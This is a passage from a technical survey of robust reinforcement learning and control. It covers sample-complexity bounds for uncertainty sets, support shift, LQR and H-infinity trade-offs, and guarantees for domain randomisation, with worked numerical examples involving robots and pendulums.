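With γ = 0.99, this limits G to 9.2 when ρ is 0.1, compared with 100 when there is no adversary. A small sample gives a more accurate average when the values lie close together. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser limit on G, and their proof requires about G/((1−γ)²ε²) samples for each state and action.

Needing less data doesn't make the resulting policy better, because the best achievable value is lower in the robust problem. If some state is worth nothing, such as one in which the robot is wrecked, no policy has a robust value above 9.2 out of a possible 100. An error of ε = 1 is therefore 11% of the robust range but only 1% of the ordinary range. With the same ε, the robust problem needs a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one, but with an error of 1% of the range in each, it needs about 11 times as many.

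In the extreme case, ρ = 1, the set contains every possible environment, so the nominal model no longer affects the answer. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that learning then needs no samples.

### Rare outcomes and the shape of the set

Like Kullback–Leibler sets, chi-squared sets let the adversary reweight only outcomes that the nominal model can produce. With both, the worst case depends heavily on how rare the bad outcomes are, and the probabilities of rare outcomes are hard to estimate.

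In the earlier comparison, the adversary could raise a bad outcome's probability from 0.001 to 0.101 with a total variation set and to about 0.021 with a Kullback–Leibler set. A chi-squared set of radius 0.111, which gives the same worst case as those two sets when the nominal probability is 0.1, lets the adversary raise it only to 0.012. If the estimate of that 0.001 is slightly too high, the worst-case probability rises by the same amount as the error with total variation, and by more than six times the error with the other two sets.

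The data may also miss the outcome completely. A thousand samples have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand event. Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets drawn around an estimate from such samples exclude the event, so the computed robust value is too high.

The formulas of Shi and colleagues imply that, for chi-squared sets with ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, robust learning needs between about 7 and 110 times as many samples as ordinary learning. When ρ is close to 1, the upper and lower bounds both grow with the fourth power of the effective horizon, compared with the third power for ordinary learning. For larger sets, the lower bound falls, then rises above the ordinary rate once ρ exceeds about 1/(1−γ)³. The upper bound doesn't fall with it, so the true requirement between the two bounds is unknown.

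Early upper bounds for Kullback–Leibler sets contained a factor of e to the power 1/(1−γ), which is about 10⁴³ when γ is 0.99. Wang and colleagues' bounds are far tighter. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the required sample is between about 11 and 96 times the ordinary one. If p is one in a million, it is between 100 and about 630,000 times the ordinary one. The requirement returns to the ordinary rate only when ρ is smaller than both p and (1−γ)², which is 0.0001 here.

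Once ρ reaches log(1/p), the adversary can choose any possible next state, and the problem becomes avoiding the worst path. Exact probabilities stop mattering, and the learner only needs to have seen every possible next state at least once. It takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome of probability p, so the number needed is proportional to 1/p and doesn't depend on ε. With p = 0.01, this is a few hundred samples for each state and action, instead of a million. But the resulting policy is designed for runs in which the worst possible outcome occurs at every step.

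### Robust safety limits

An engineer may also want a policy to respect a safety limit in the worst case. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, consider runs of H steps in which the policy must maximise its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case safety score above a threshold. With the idealised sampler, their method needs about SAH⁵/ε² samples for each of the three kinds of set.

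Even with a rectangular set, the best policy here may need memory. In one of their examples, the robot first receives either one point of reward or one point of safety at random, then chooses which kind to collect next. It must average at least one safety point per run. A policy that remembers the first point can always choose the other kind and end every run with one of each. If the adversary can shift the initial 50–50 chance by 5 percentage points either way, a policy without memory must choose safety 55% of the time, and its worst-case reward is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. The learner therefore has to track how much of the safety requirement remains, as well as the state.

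### States that training never visits

The idealised sampler can start from any state, but a learner that interacts with its training environment sees only the states its own actions lead to, which may not include the states that matter in deployment. Lu and colleagues call this problem *support shift* and prove that it can make learning impossible.

The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Every run starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In training the system never leaves the good state, but the total variation set allows the adversary to send it to the bad state with probability ρ. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, and the learner doesn't know which.

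Suppose the better action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, and ρ is 0.1. Choosing the wrong action lowers the robust value by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06. Training never reaches the bad state, so even after a million runs the learner can't tell which action is better. A robot that never falls in training has the same difficulty learning to get up. If training reaches the bad state with probability 2^−H, the learner still needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with H.

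An engineer with a simulator can often avoid the problem by starting some runs in the bad state, which provides the data that the idealised sampler would have supplied. On a physical machine, or in a simulator that always starts from the same place, some other assumption is necessary.

Lu and colleagues also assume that the lowest optimal robust value of any state is zero. This holds, for example, if a wrecked robot stays wrecked and earns no further reward. The adversary then does the most damage by moving probability to a zero-value state, and the learner doesn't need to know anything else about what happens there. The worst-case expected next value becomes 1−ρ times the lowest expected value obtainable by reweighting the outcomes that training produces, with no outcome's probability growing by more than a factor of 1/(1−ρ).

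Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about min(H, 1/ρ) × SAH²/ε² runs. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's robust value, adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and picks the action with the highest upper estimate. As with the sampler, a larger ρ reduces the number of runs.

The assumption removes the need to learn about unvisited states, but the policy doesn't learn what to do in them. A robot trained this way may not know how to get up after a fall. Its robust value is still correct, because the worst case is a wreck rather than a fall. If the real environment causes falls but no wrecks, the robot may do much worse than one that had practised getting up.

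The July 2026 version of the paper applies the result to a shop that orders stock while demand may shift. A backlog above a set limit puts the shop in an emergency state with no further reward, so the assumption holds. Suppose the shop can store up to 50 items, owe customers up to 10 and order up to 20 at a time, each run lasts 30 days, and ρ is 0.1. For an error of a tenth of the maximum return, the formula gives about 1.2 million runs, ignoring constants. That is about 100,000 years of trading, so the shop would have to learn in a simulator.

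### Disputed results for learning by interaction

Dong and colleagues (2022) claimed to avoid such assumptions with an efficient algorithm for total variation uncertainty sets when training can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues report an essential flaw in the proof.

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) give rates for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets, and say these rates need no structural assumption. For chi-squared sets, the rate is H⁵(1+ρ)SA/ε² steps of interaction. They argue that rarely visited states cause no difficulty because these sets handle uncertainty more smoothly than total variation does.

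An example suggests otherwise. Suppose a robot reaches a certain ledge only if 20 fair coin tosses all come up tails, and even the best action on the ledge earns less than the robot would elsewhere. Training reaches the ledge about once in a million runs. A chi-squared set of radius 1 lets the adversary make every toss come up tails, so in the worst case the robot always ends up there. The learner can't know which action is best on the ledge until it has visited the ledge. Going from 20 tosses to 40 raises the number of runs needed from about a million to about a trillion, whereas doubling both H and S in the claimed rate multiplies the number of steps by only 64.

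The claim also conflicts with an earlier lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues list in their comparison. That bound grows with the largest ratio between how often the worst case visits a state and how often training visits it, which is about a million in the coin-toss example. The chi-squared rate may still hold when this ratio is small. For Kullback–Leibler sets, the upper bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for runs of only 10 steps, so the bound has little practical meaning even if correct.

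### Fixed datasets and large state spaces

Engineers often have only a record of past operation and can't collect more data. For a dataset that includes every state-action pair, Shi and colleagues show that the total variation and chi-squared upper bounds still hold if 1/μ replaces SA, where μ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, data spread evenly across the pairs gives 1/μ = 10,000. If the rarest pair makes up only one transition in a million, the upper bounds on the data needed are 100 times as large.

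Blanchet and colleagues (2023) relax the requirement to cover every pair. According to Lu and colleagues, the Blanchet method needs about CS²AH⁴/ε² samples, where C measures how well the data cover what the best robust policy would encounter in the environments in the set. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can check this kind of coverage condition in practice, because the best policy is unknown and the set contains infinitely many environments. A log from a robot that never fell contains no data about falls, which is the same gap that training without falls leaves.

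All the rates so far depend on the number of states, so they can't be applied directly to the walking robot. If each of its 48 inputs took only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁸ states. Liu and Xu gave the first proof without this dependence for learning by interaction. They build the transition probabilities from d basic distributions with known weights, as Gu and colleagues do. After K runs, the average shortfall is about d²H²/√K.

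Total variation sets are important here too because they make the robust value of an action a linear function of the weights, so the learner can fit it by linear regression. The formulas for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets contain a square root or a logarithm, which makes them nonlinear. Liu and Xu warn that the resulting errors can grow as the recursion carries them back from later steps to earlier ones. Their method also requires a state in which the system has failed and earns no reward, for the same reason as in Lu and colleagues' work.

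In 2025, Gu and colleagues proved the same d²H²/√K rate for a method better suited to continuous actions, such as joint positions. Liu and Xu's method must find the single best action at every step, which can be impractical when there are infinitely many. Gu and colleagues instead adjust the probabilities of a reference policy, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. Both guarantees still require impractically many samples. With d = 10 and H = 100 (two seconds of walking), guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 10 would take about ten billion runs, ignoring constant factors. Neither proof covers a neural network that learns its own features.

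### Deployment environments outside the set

More samples improve the learner's estimate of the training environment, but they don't show how far the real robot differs from it. The theorems take ρ as given, so their guarantee still depends on the set containing the deployment environment.

With total variation, a small miss causes a limited loss. Suppose the deployment environment lies at distance ρ + δ from the nominal model. Moving the extra δ of probability lowers the expected next value by at most δG, which adds up to at most γδG/(1−γ) over a whole run. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, a miss of δ = 0.001 lowers the robust value by at most 0.9. A miss of 0.01 could lower it by as much as 9.1, nearly all of the 9.2 that the best policy could have guaranteed.

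Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets offer no protection against outcomes that the nominal model rules out, because the sets exclude those outcomes at any radius.

This problem is severe for robots because most physics simulators are deterministic. Given the same state and action, a simulated robot with a slightly wrong mass ends up a fraction of a millimetre from where the real one would. The two next-state distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Adding random noise to the simulator makes the distributions overlap. *Wasserstein distances* address the problem more directly by measuring how far apart the outcomes are. Wang and colleagues list studies of sets built from these distances but caution that results for one kind of set may not carry over to another.

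## Proofs for linear systems: trusting the model, guarding against error, or averaging

Control engineers often describe a machine by linear equations and measure the mismatch between simulator and machine as an error in the coefficients. A simulator with a slightly wrong mass then counts as close to the real machine, even if both are deterministic. Linear equations are accurate for many machines near an operating point, such as a pendulum close to upright. They are also simple enough for researchers to calculate the sim-to-real gap exactly.

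### The linear quadratic regulator

A linear system evolves according to

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

Here x is the state, u is the control input, w is random noise, and the matrices A and B contain the coefficients. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R set the penalties on the state's deviation from zero and on control effort. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) problem is to find the controller with the lowest average cost per step. The best controller is u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix called the *gain*. Engineers find K by solving the algebraic Riccati equation. Since the objective is now a cost, the worst case is the highest value instead of the lowest.

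Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with one state and one input, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), and a controller u = kx. Each step multiplies the state by a + k and adds noise. If a + k lies between −1 and 1, deviations die out. With a state penalty of 1, an effort penalty of 1,000 and noise of variance 1, the average cost is then

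C(k, a) = (1 + 1000k²)/(1 − (a + k)²).

Otherwise deviations grow without limit and the cost is infinite.

Suppose the true value of a is 1.05. The best gain is −0.106, and it costs 112.4 per step. An engineer who estimates a as 1.01, less than 4% too low, and treats the estimate as exact will choose a gain of −0.0424. In the model, each step multiplies the state by 0.968, and the engineer expects a cost of 43.9. On the real system the factor is 1.008, so a deviation doubles about every 92 steps and the cost is infinite. The cost function in this example penalises control effort heavily, so the design uses barely enough effort to stabilise the model and leaves little room for error.

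### Stability margins and H-infinity control

By 1978, control theorists knew that an LQR controller has a guaranteed tolerance if it measures the whole state in continuous time. For example, the system stays stable even if the actuators deliver only slightly more than half the intended force. But most machines lack sensors for some of their states, so the controller has to estimate them, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that an LQR controller using a Kalman filter has no guaranteed tolerance.

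Doyle proved this with a system that has two states, one input and one sensor. The controller is optimal for the model, but an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable when the state penalty is 60 times the effort penalty and the process noise is 60 times as intense as the sensor noise. As these ratios grow, the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

*H-infinity control* makes tolerance of model error part of the objective. It relies on the small-gain theorem, which the one-state example illustrates. If the true coefficient is a + Δ, the extra term Δx(t) acts like a disturbance that the state generates. Suppose the controlled system amplifies disturbances by at most a factor G. If |Δ| × G is below 1, each trip around the feedback loop returns a smaller disturbance than the last, and the effect dies out. The controller with gain −0.0424 has G = 1/(1 − 0.968),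 or about 31, in the model. It therefore tolerates any error in a below about 0.032, even one that changes over time, but the actual error was 0.04.

An H-infinity controller minimises the worst amplification of any disturbance, and in exchange it gives up performance under ordinary random noise.

### The cost of tolerating disturbances

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, calculated how much performance a controller loses by guarding against error. They add an adversary that injects its own disturbance on top of the random noise and is penalised by c (γ² in the paper) for each unit of squared disturbance. Without random noise, the worst disturbance is a fixed matrix times the model's predicted next state, so it has the same effect as an error in A and B.

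When c is very large, the adversary does almost nothing and the best controller is the LQR controller. As c falls towards the lowest value at which any controller can keep the cost finite, the best controller approaches the H-infinity controller. A modified Riccati equation gives the best controller for each value in between. The results for the one-state system with a = 1.05 are as follows.

| Controller | Gain | Average cost under random noise | Worst total cost per unit of squared disturbance |
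|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | −0.106 | 112 | 3,895 |
| Penalty c = 2,000 | −0.204 | 150 | 1,796 |
| H-infinity | −1.05 | 1,104 | 1,104 |

Compared with LQR, the intermediate controller more than halves the worst amplification, and its cost under ordinary noise is a third higher. The H-infinity controller reduces the worst amplification by roughly another 40%, but its cost under ordinary noise is almost ten times that of LQR.

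Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the increase in ordinary cost. For large c, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/c². In the one-state example, raising c from 4,000 to 8,000 cuts the increase from 7.0 to 1.6.

The bounds also show which systems face a severe trade-off. The upper bound is large when the system has poor *controllability*, meaning that the inputs only weakly affect some part of the state. The lower bound is large when disturbances can push the system far from zero while the LQR controller is running. A machine whose actuators can easily steer it in every direction therefore gives up little by being robust. Simulations of a two-state system followed this pattern. The input changed the velocity, which changed the position through an adjustable coefficient. As the coefficient shrank, the gap in ordinary cost between the robust and LQR controllers widened.

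Poor sensors have a similar effect. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds for estimating the state from measurements, where the trade-off worsens when the measurements reveal some part of the state only weakly. In simulations that combined estimation with control, weak actuation and weak sensing compounded each other. The upper bounds can be very loose. In a one-state estimation problem, the upper bound was several orders of magnitude above the true cost, while the lower bound stayed close to it.

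The control theorems apply to an adversary that is penalised. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the same properties matter when the adversary instead has a fixed budget, and their simulations support this. In the 2022 paper, they also tested a fixed-budget robust controller on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under purely random noise, it did almost as well as LQR. When the average disturbance drifted slowly up and down, it did better than LQR, H-infinity and a mixture of the two, although it had not been designed for that disturbance or its frequency.

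### Three designs from the same data

The size of the model error has so far been arbitrary. An engineer who estimates A and B from experiments can also use the data to estimate how large the error is likely to be. Fujinami and colleagues consider N experiments, each a run of T steps with random inputs. They fit A and B by least squares and compare three ways of using the estimates.

*Certainty equivalence* treats the estimated model as exact and solves the LQR problem for it. *Robust control* minimises the worst-case cost over all systems in a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. *Domain randomisation* minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the same ellipsoid.

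Let θ stand for all d unknown coefficients together, with true value θ* and estimate θ̂. The *Fisher information* matrix FI measures how much one experiment reveals about each coefficient, and after many experiments the estimation error has a covariance of about FI⁻¹/N. The ellipsoid contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(N·FI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ 16(d + log(2/δ)),

with FI estimated from the data. It is narrow in directions that the experiments measure well, and for large enough N it contains the true system with probability at least 1 − δ. It is also generous. With 18 coefficients and δ = 0.05, it is about 3.5 times as wide in every direction as the standard 95% ellipsoid for large samples.

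The measure of success is the *excess cost*, C(K, θ*) − C(K*, θ*), which expresses the sim-to-real gap as a difference in cost between the chosen gain K and the best gain for the true system, K*. The robust design minimises the largest excess cost, or regret, over the ellipsoid instead of the largest cost. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is nonstandard and say they chose it because it simplifies the analysis.

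The one-state example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the estimate is 1.01 and the data place a between 0.95 and 1.07.

| Design | Gain | Cost if a is 1.01 | Cost if a is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 43.9 | Infinite |
| Domain randomisation | −0.093 | 60.6 | 114.7 |
| Smallest worst excess cost | −0.101 | 64.3 | 112.7 |
| Smallest worst cost | −0.142 | 85.6 | 120.4 |

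The last design is the LQR controller for the largest plausible value, 1.07. All three designs that allow for error stabilise the true system, and their costs are within about 7% of the lowest possible cost, 112.4. If the estimate had been exactly right, their costs would have been between 38% and 95% higher than that of certainty equivalence.

Averaging is more cautious here than for the robot with two gaits, where it could allow a return of 0 on slippery floors. An unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails to stabilise even a small share of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost. A controller chosen by domain randomisation over the ellipsoid must therefore stabilise almost every system in it.

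Fujinami and colleagues show that designing for the largest plausible a stabilises the system for any interval between 0.3 and 1.8. Stability is therefore easy to secure in this example, but a wide interval leads to a high control cost. If the data allowed every value from 0.3 to 1.8, the design for 1.8 would have a control cost of about 1,611 on the true system, 14 times the minimum.

### How quickly more data reduces the excess cost

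The excess cost is zero when the estimate is exact and can never be negative, so its slope at the true value is zero. For a small estimation error e, it is therefore approximately ½eᵀHe, where the matrix H contains the second derivatives of the excess cost with respect to the estimate. H is large for coefficients whose errors lead to a much worse controller. Since e has a covariance of about FI⁻¹/N, the average excess cost of certainty equivalence is about

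½ tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. A coefficient contributes a lot if the controller is sensitive to it and the experiments reveal little about it.

Wagenmaker and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can improve on tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N by more than a constant factor when N is large. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation over the ellipsoid also achieves this rate. For robust control, they prove a bound of d‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The robust bound in effect treats every coefficient as if it were as harmful as the worst one. If two coefficients contribute 10 and 0.1, the trace is 10.1 and the robust term is 2 × 10 = 20. A system with three states and three inputs has 18 coefficients, so with a diagonal matrix the robust term can be up to 18 times the trace.

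| Design | Leading term of the excess cost | Sufficient number of experiments grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust control | d‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N | The larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomisation | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(1, ‖B‖)¹⁶ |

The table leaves out constants and factors that all three designs share. The robust term is only an upper bound, and Fujinami and colleagues have no matching lower bound. They conjecture that the robust design's disadvantage is real, because a worst-case design always guards against the most harmful direction of error.

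Earlier results had suggested a much larger penalty for robustness. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in 2019 that the excess cost of certainty equivalence falls as 1/N, whereas a 2020 analysis of robust control by Dean and colleagues gave only 1/√N. Increasing N from 100 experiments to 10,000 would cut the first bound by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. The new proof gives 1/N for robust control as well, at least in the version that minimises the worst excess cost. The remaining gap between the two methods is a factor that doesn't grow with N.

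The leading terms show no advantage for domain randomisation over certainty equivalence. The bound for domain randomisation increases with the spread of the sampled systems, so with plentiful data the best spread would be zero, which is certainty equivalence. Any benefit from randomisation must therefore come when data are scarce. Fujinami and colleagues chose the full ellipsoid because it is about as wide as the distribution can be without worsening the rate.

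### How much data the bounds require

Each bound applies only after a minimum number of experiments, the *burn-in*. Before that, the estimate may be so poor that the controller fails to stabilise the true system. The last column of the table shows how the proved burn-in grows. P is the solution of the Riccati equation and is large when even the best controller has a high cost. The radius r describes how easy it is to stabilise systems near the true one. Any set of systems within r of the true one must contain at least one whose own LQR controller stabilises the whole set.

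In the one-state example, P is 112.4 and r is 0.75, so the expressions come to about 3 × 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence, 4 × 10²² for domain randomisation and 1.6 × 10⁸ for robust control. These values are sufficient, but Fujinami and colleagues stress that they may be far from necessary, so they don't show how many experiments an engineer needs. For instance, a general theorem guarantees r only up to 2 × 10⁻¹³ here, while a direct calculation gives 0.75.

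The proofs therefore show only that robust control has a smaller sufficient burn-in on many systems. The proved burn-in for domain randomisation is larger than for certainty equivalence, although experiments show the opposite. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true burn-in for domain randomisation lies between those of robust control and certainty equivalence. They can't yet prove this because a controller with a low average cost over a wide ellipsoid might still have a very high cost close to the true system.

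Their simulations agree with the conjecture. The simulated system has three states and three inputs, and without control its deviations grow by up to 2.4% per step. They repeated the comparison with 500 random seeds. Robust control and domain randomisation both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. With more data, the median excess cost of domain randomisation fell faster than that of robust control, and eventually fell as fast as that of certainty equivalence.

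They also simulated a nonlinear pendulum with 100 seeds, using controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. Domain randomisation again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce, and with more data the two improved at the same rate. The test did not include a robust controller. Robust design requires solving demanding matrix inequalities even for linear systems, and is hard to extend to nonlinear ones. Certainty equivalence and domain randomisation need only gradients, which suits them to large simulators.

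All of these theorems assume that the true system is linear and that the fitted model has the right form, so they cover only sampling error. Fujinami and colleagues note that much of domain randomisation's success in robotics comes from tolerating models of the wrong form, a case their theory doesn't address.

### Finding the controller with the best average

The LQR problem for one system has an exact solution, but nobody knows a formula for the gain K that minimises the average cost over several systems. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent can find it. The method draws M systems, calculates how their average cost changes with each entry of K, moves K a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats.

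The starting gain must stabilise every sampled system, because otherwise the cost is infinite and has no usable gradient. To find such a gain, the method multiplies A and B by √γ, with the discount factor γ small enough that all the systems are stable without any control. It then improves the gain for these easier systems, raises γ a little, and repeats these two steps until γ reaches 1.

For a single system, any gain with zero gradient is the best one. With several systems, the individual gradients could cancel at a gain that isn't the best. The proof excludes this only if the systems are almost identical. For one-state systems like the earlier example, the permitted spread in a is about 10⁻¹⁷, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. This limit probably comes from the method of proof. In simulations, gradient descent worked for pendulums whose masses and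 lengths varied between 0.75 and 1.25, and Fujinami and colleagues found no failures due to spread except where no single controller could stabilise all the systems. On a physical rotary pendulum, the domain-randomised controller succeeded more often than an LQR controller based on the same rough estimates.

They also tried replacing the average cost with (1/t) log E[exp(tJ)], where J is the cost on a random system. The dual formula for Kullback–Leibler sets uses the same kind of exponential average. It approaches the ordinary average as t goes to 0 and the worst case as t grows, so t sets the compromise between the two. Gradient descent converged in simulation for t = 1, but they gave no proof of convergence.

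Using a fixed sample of M systems introduces an error that shrinks as 1/√M. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) presents a method that avoids this error by drawing new systems at every step, as roboticists usually do. Nguyen-Le and Matni prove that, with high probability, the method gets within any chosen distance of the lowest average cost, again for very similar systems. They also ran 1,000 simulated trials with a pole balanced on a cart, varying the pole's length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres and using eight systems per step. Drawing new systems gave lower costs and more consistent controllers than keeping the same eight, but took 22% longer.

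Gradient steps that are too large can make some of the sampled systems unstable. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) solve a single linear equation for a new gain that accounts for all the systems, then move the current gain only part of the way towards it. They prove that there is always a step size that keeps every sampled system stable and lowers the average cost. Their proof of fast convergence to the best gain assumes that the average cost has the favourable shape that Fujinami's group could establish only for nearly identical systems.

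### Controllers with memory

Some sets of systems vary too much for one fixed gain to stabilise them all. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coefficient a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A gain k stabilises the first system only if it lies between −2.1 and −0.1, and the second only if it lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so no fixed gain stabilises both.

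A controller that uses the previous state, u(t) = −0.21x(t−1), stabilises both systems. If a is 1.1, the previous state usually has the same sign as the current one, so the input pushes against the current state. If a is −1.1, the sign has usually flipped, so the input pushes the other way, as it must to stabilise that system. Together with the current state, the previous state therefore indicates which system is being controlled. Robust design with a fixed gain on the current state cannot use this information, whatever uncertainty set the engineer chooses.

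Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the best linear controller with a given length of memory, provided that the sampled systems are similar enough. They also give a procedure that starts without memory and adds one past state whenever progress stalls. On ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths from 0.5 to 5.0, the cost began to fall substantially once the controller used five states, the current one and four earlier ones.

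The proof permits less spread between systems as memory grows, even though the purpose of memory is to handle more. The theorem doesn't cover the example with a = ±1.1. If the uncertain coefficient is instead the effect of the input, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t) + w(t) with b equal to 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller stabilises both systems, whatever its memory. The controller would have to identify the sign of b and adapt to it, which requires a nonlinear policy.

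## Proofs about domain randomisation: what averaging over simulators guarantees

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over a set of simulators, so a policy can have a high average and still do very poorly in one of them. Chen and colleagues nevertheless proved a bound on the sim-to-real gap, rather than on the return, that holds for every simulator in the set. The bound requires a policy that can use everything it has observed since the run began.

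### From an average to a worst case

The model has M simulators with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. At the start of each run, the training program draws one of them, each with probability 1/M, and keeps it for all H steps. The policy doesn't receive the result of the draw. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and isn't discounted, so a policy's return can be at most H below the best possible return. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return and that one of the M simulators is the real environment.

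A policy's loss in a simulator is its regret there (its shortfall from the best available return), which is never negative. Suppose a reference policy has a loss of at most C in each of the M simulators. Its average loss is then at most C. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average return and therefore the lowest average loss, so its average loss is also at most C. Its M losses then add up to at most MC, and because none is negative, no single loss exceeds MC.

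The robot with two gaits illustrates the argument. Suppose that three of its four simulated floors are normal and one is slippery. The slow gait loses at most 3 on any floor, so the gait with the best average loses at most 4 × 3 = 12 on any floor. The fast gait has the best average and loses 6 on the slippery floor, which is within the bound but more than the slow gait loses on any floor.

The reference policy has to exist, but training doesn't have to find it. If training stops at an average return η below the best, the bound becomes M(C + η), so the training error is also multiplied by M. A policy trained to minimise its largest loss would lose at most C, so the factor of M comes entirely from averaging.

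### Identifying the environment while acting

To find a reference policy with a small C, Chen and colleagues assume that mistakes are reversible. In every simulator, for any two states, some policy can get from the first to the second in at most D steps on average, where D is the *diameter*. They also assume that the simulators are distinguishable. For any two simulators, some state and action give next-state probabilities whose absolute differences sum to at least δ. This sum is twice the total variation distance.

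The reference policy compares two candidate simulators by going to the state where their predictions differ most and trying the relevant action many times. It then discards the candidate under which the observed outcomes were less likely. After M − 1 comparisons, one candidate remains, and the policy acts optimally for that candidate until the run ends.

The best route to the test state depends on which environment the policy is in, so the policy tries each simulator's fastest route in turn, for 2D steps each. The route for the real environment succeeds at least half the time, so each visit takes at most about 8DM steps on average.

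A wrong identification could cost up to H, so its probability has to be about 1/H. The number of tests required for this grows only with the logarithm of H. After multiplying by M, the bound on the domain-randomised policy's gap is, up to a constant,

DM³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴,

where S is the number of states. This grows as log³(H). *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* removes H from the squared logarithm, which reduces the growth to log(H).

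The factor of 1/δ⁴ makes the bound very loose. Suppose a foot slips on 6% of steps on one simulated floor and on 12% on the other, so δ is 0.12. A direct calculation shows that 2,440 steps, or 49 seconds of walking, are enough to tell the floors apart with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error. For a run of a million steps, the tightened formula gives about 1.7 million tests if its constant is 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M and δ may not be tight.

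### Simulators that are hard to tell apart

Two simulators may be so similar that no run is long enough to distinguish them. A different reference policy handles this case without identifying the environment. It acts optimally for the candidate simulator with the highest predicted reward per step and compares the predicted transitions with the observed ones. If they match, the policy earns about the predicted reward, which is at least as much as the real environment's best policy would earn. If they don't match, the policy discards that candidate and tries the next.

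A wrong candidate that stays in use for n steps can cost about D√(n log(MH)) before the mismatch becomes statistically clear. The total over M candidates is largest when each lasts equally long, which gives C = D√(MH log(MH)). Multiplying by M bounds the gap of the domain-randomised policy by about

D√(M³H log(MH)).

The numbers of states and actions don't appear in this bound, because all M simulators are known in advance and the policy only has to identify which one to act on.

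Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a gap that grows more slowly than √H. They construct M environments that are identical except for which action is slightly better than the others in a particular state. Finding that action takes many trials because its advantage is small, and every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH) in at least one of the environments.

The upper bound becomes useful only for very long runs. With D = 10, M = 10 and a constant of 1, it gives the following values.

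| Steps in a run | Time at fifty steps a second | Bound on the gap | Share of the largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5.6 hours | 1.3 million | 127% |
| 10⁸ | 23 days | 14.4 million | 14% |

Below about 1.7 million steps, the bound exceeds H, so it guarantees nothing. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound. For example, with 100 simulators, a diameter of 40 and 10⁸ steps, the lower bound is about 0.6% of the largest possible loss, while the upper bound is far above 100%.

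### Memory and caution

Both reference policies need memory, since their actions depend on what happened earlier in the run. To see how much memory can help, suppose the robot with two gaits walks for an hour on one floor, and its scores are points per minute. A minute of fast walking shows whether the floor is slippery. The averages below assume that one floor in four is slippery.

| Policy | Normal floor | Slippery floor | Largest loss | Average |
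|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 600 | 0 | 360 | 450 |
| Always slow | 420 | 360 | 180 | 405 |
| Fast for a minute, then the better gait | 600 | 354 | 6 | 538.5 |

The average rule selects the policy that tests the floor. The worst-case rule from the robust objective selects the cautious policy because its lowest return is 360, compared with 354 for the policy that tests the floor. The cautious policy therefore earns 6 points more on slippery floors but 180 fewer on normal ones. Over ten hours, its largest loss would grow to 1,800 points, while the policy that tests the floor would still lose at most 6.

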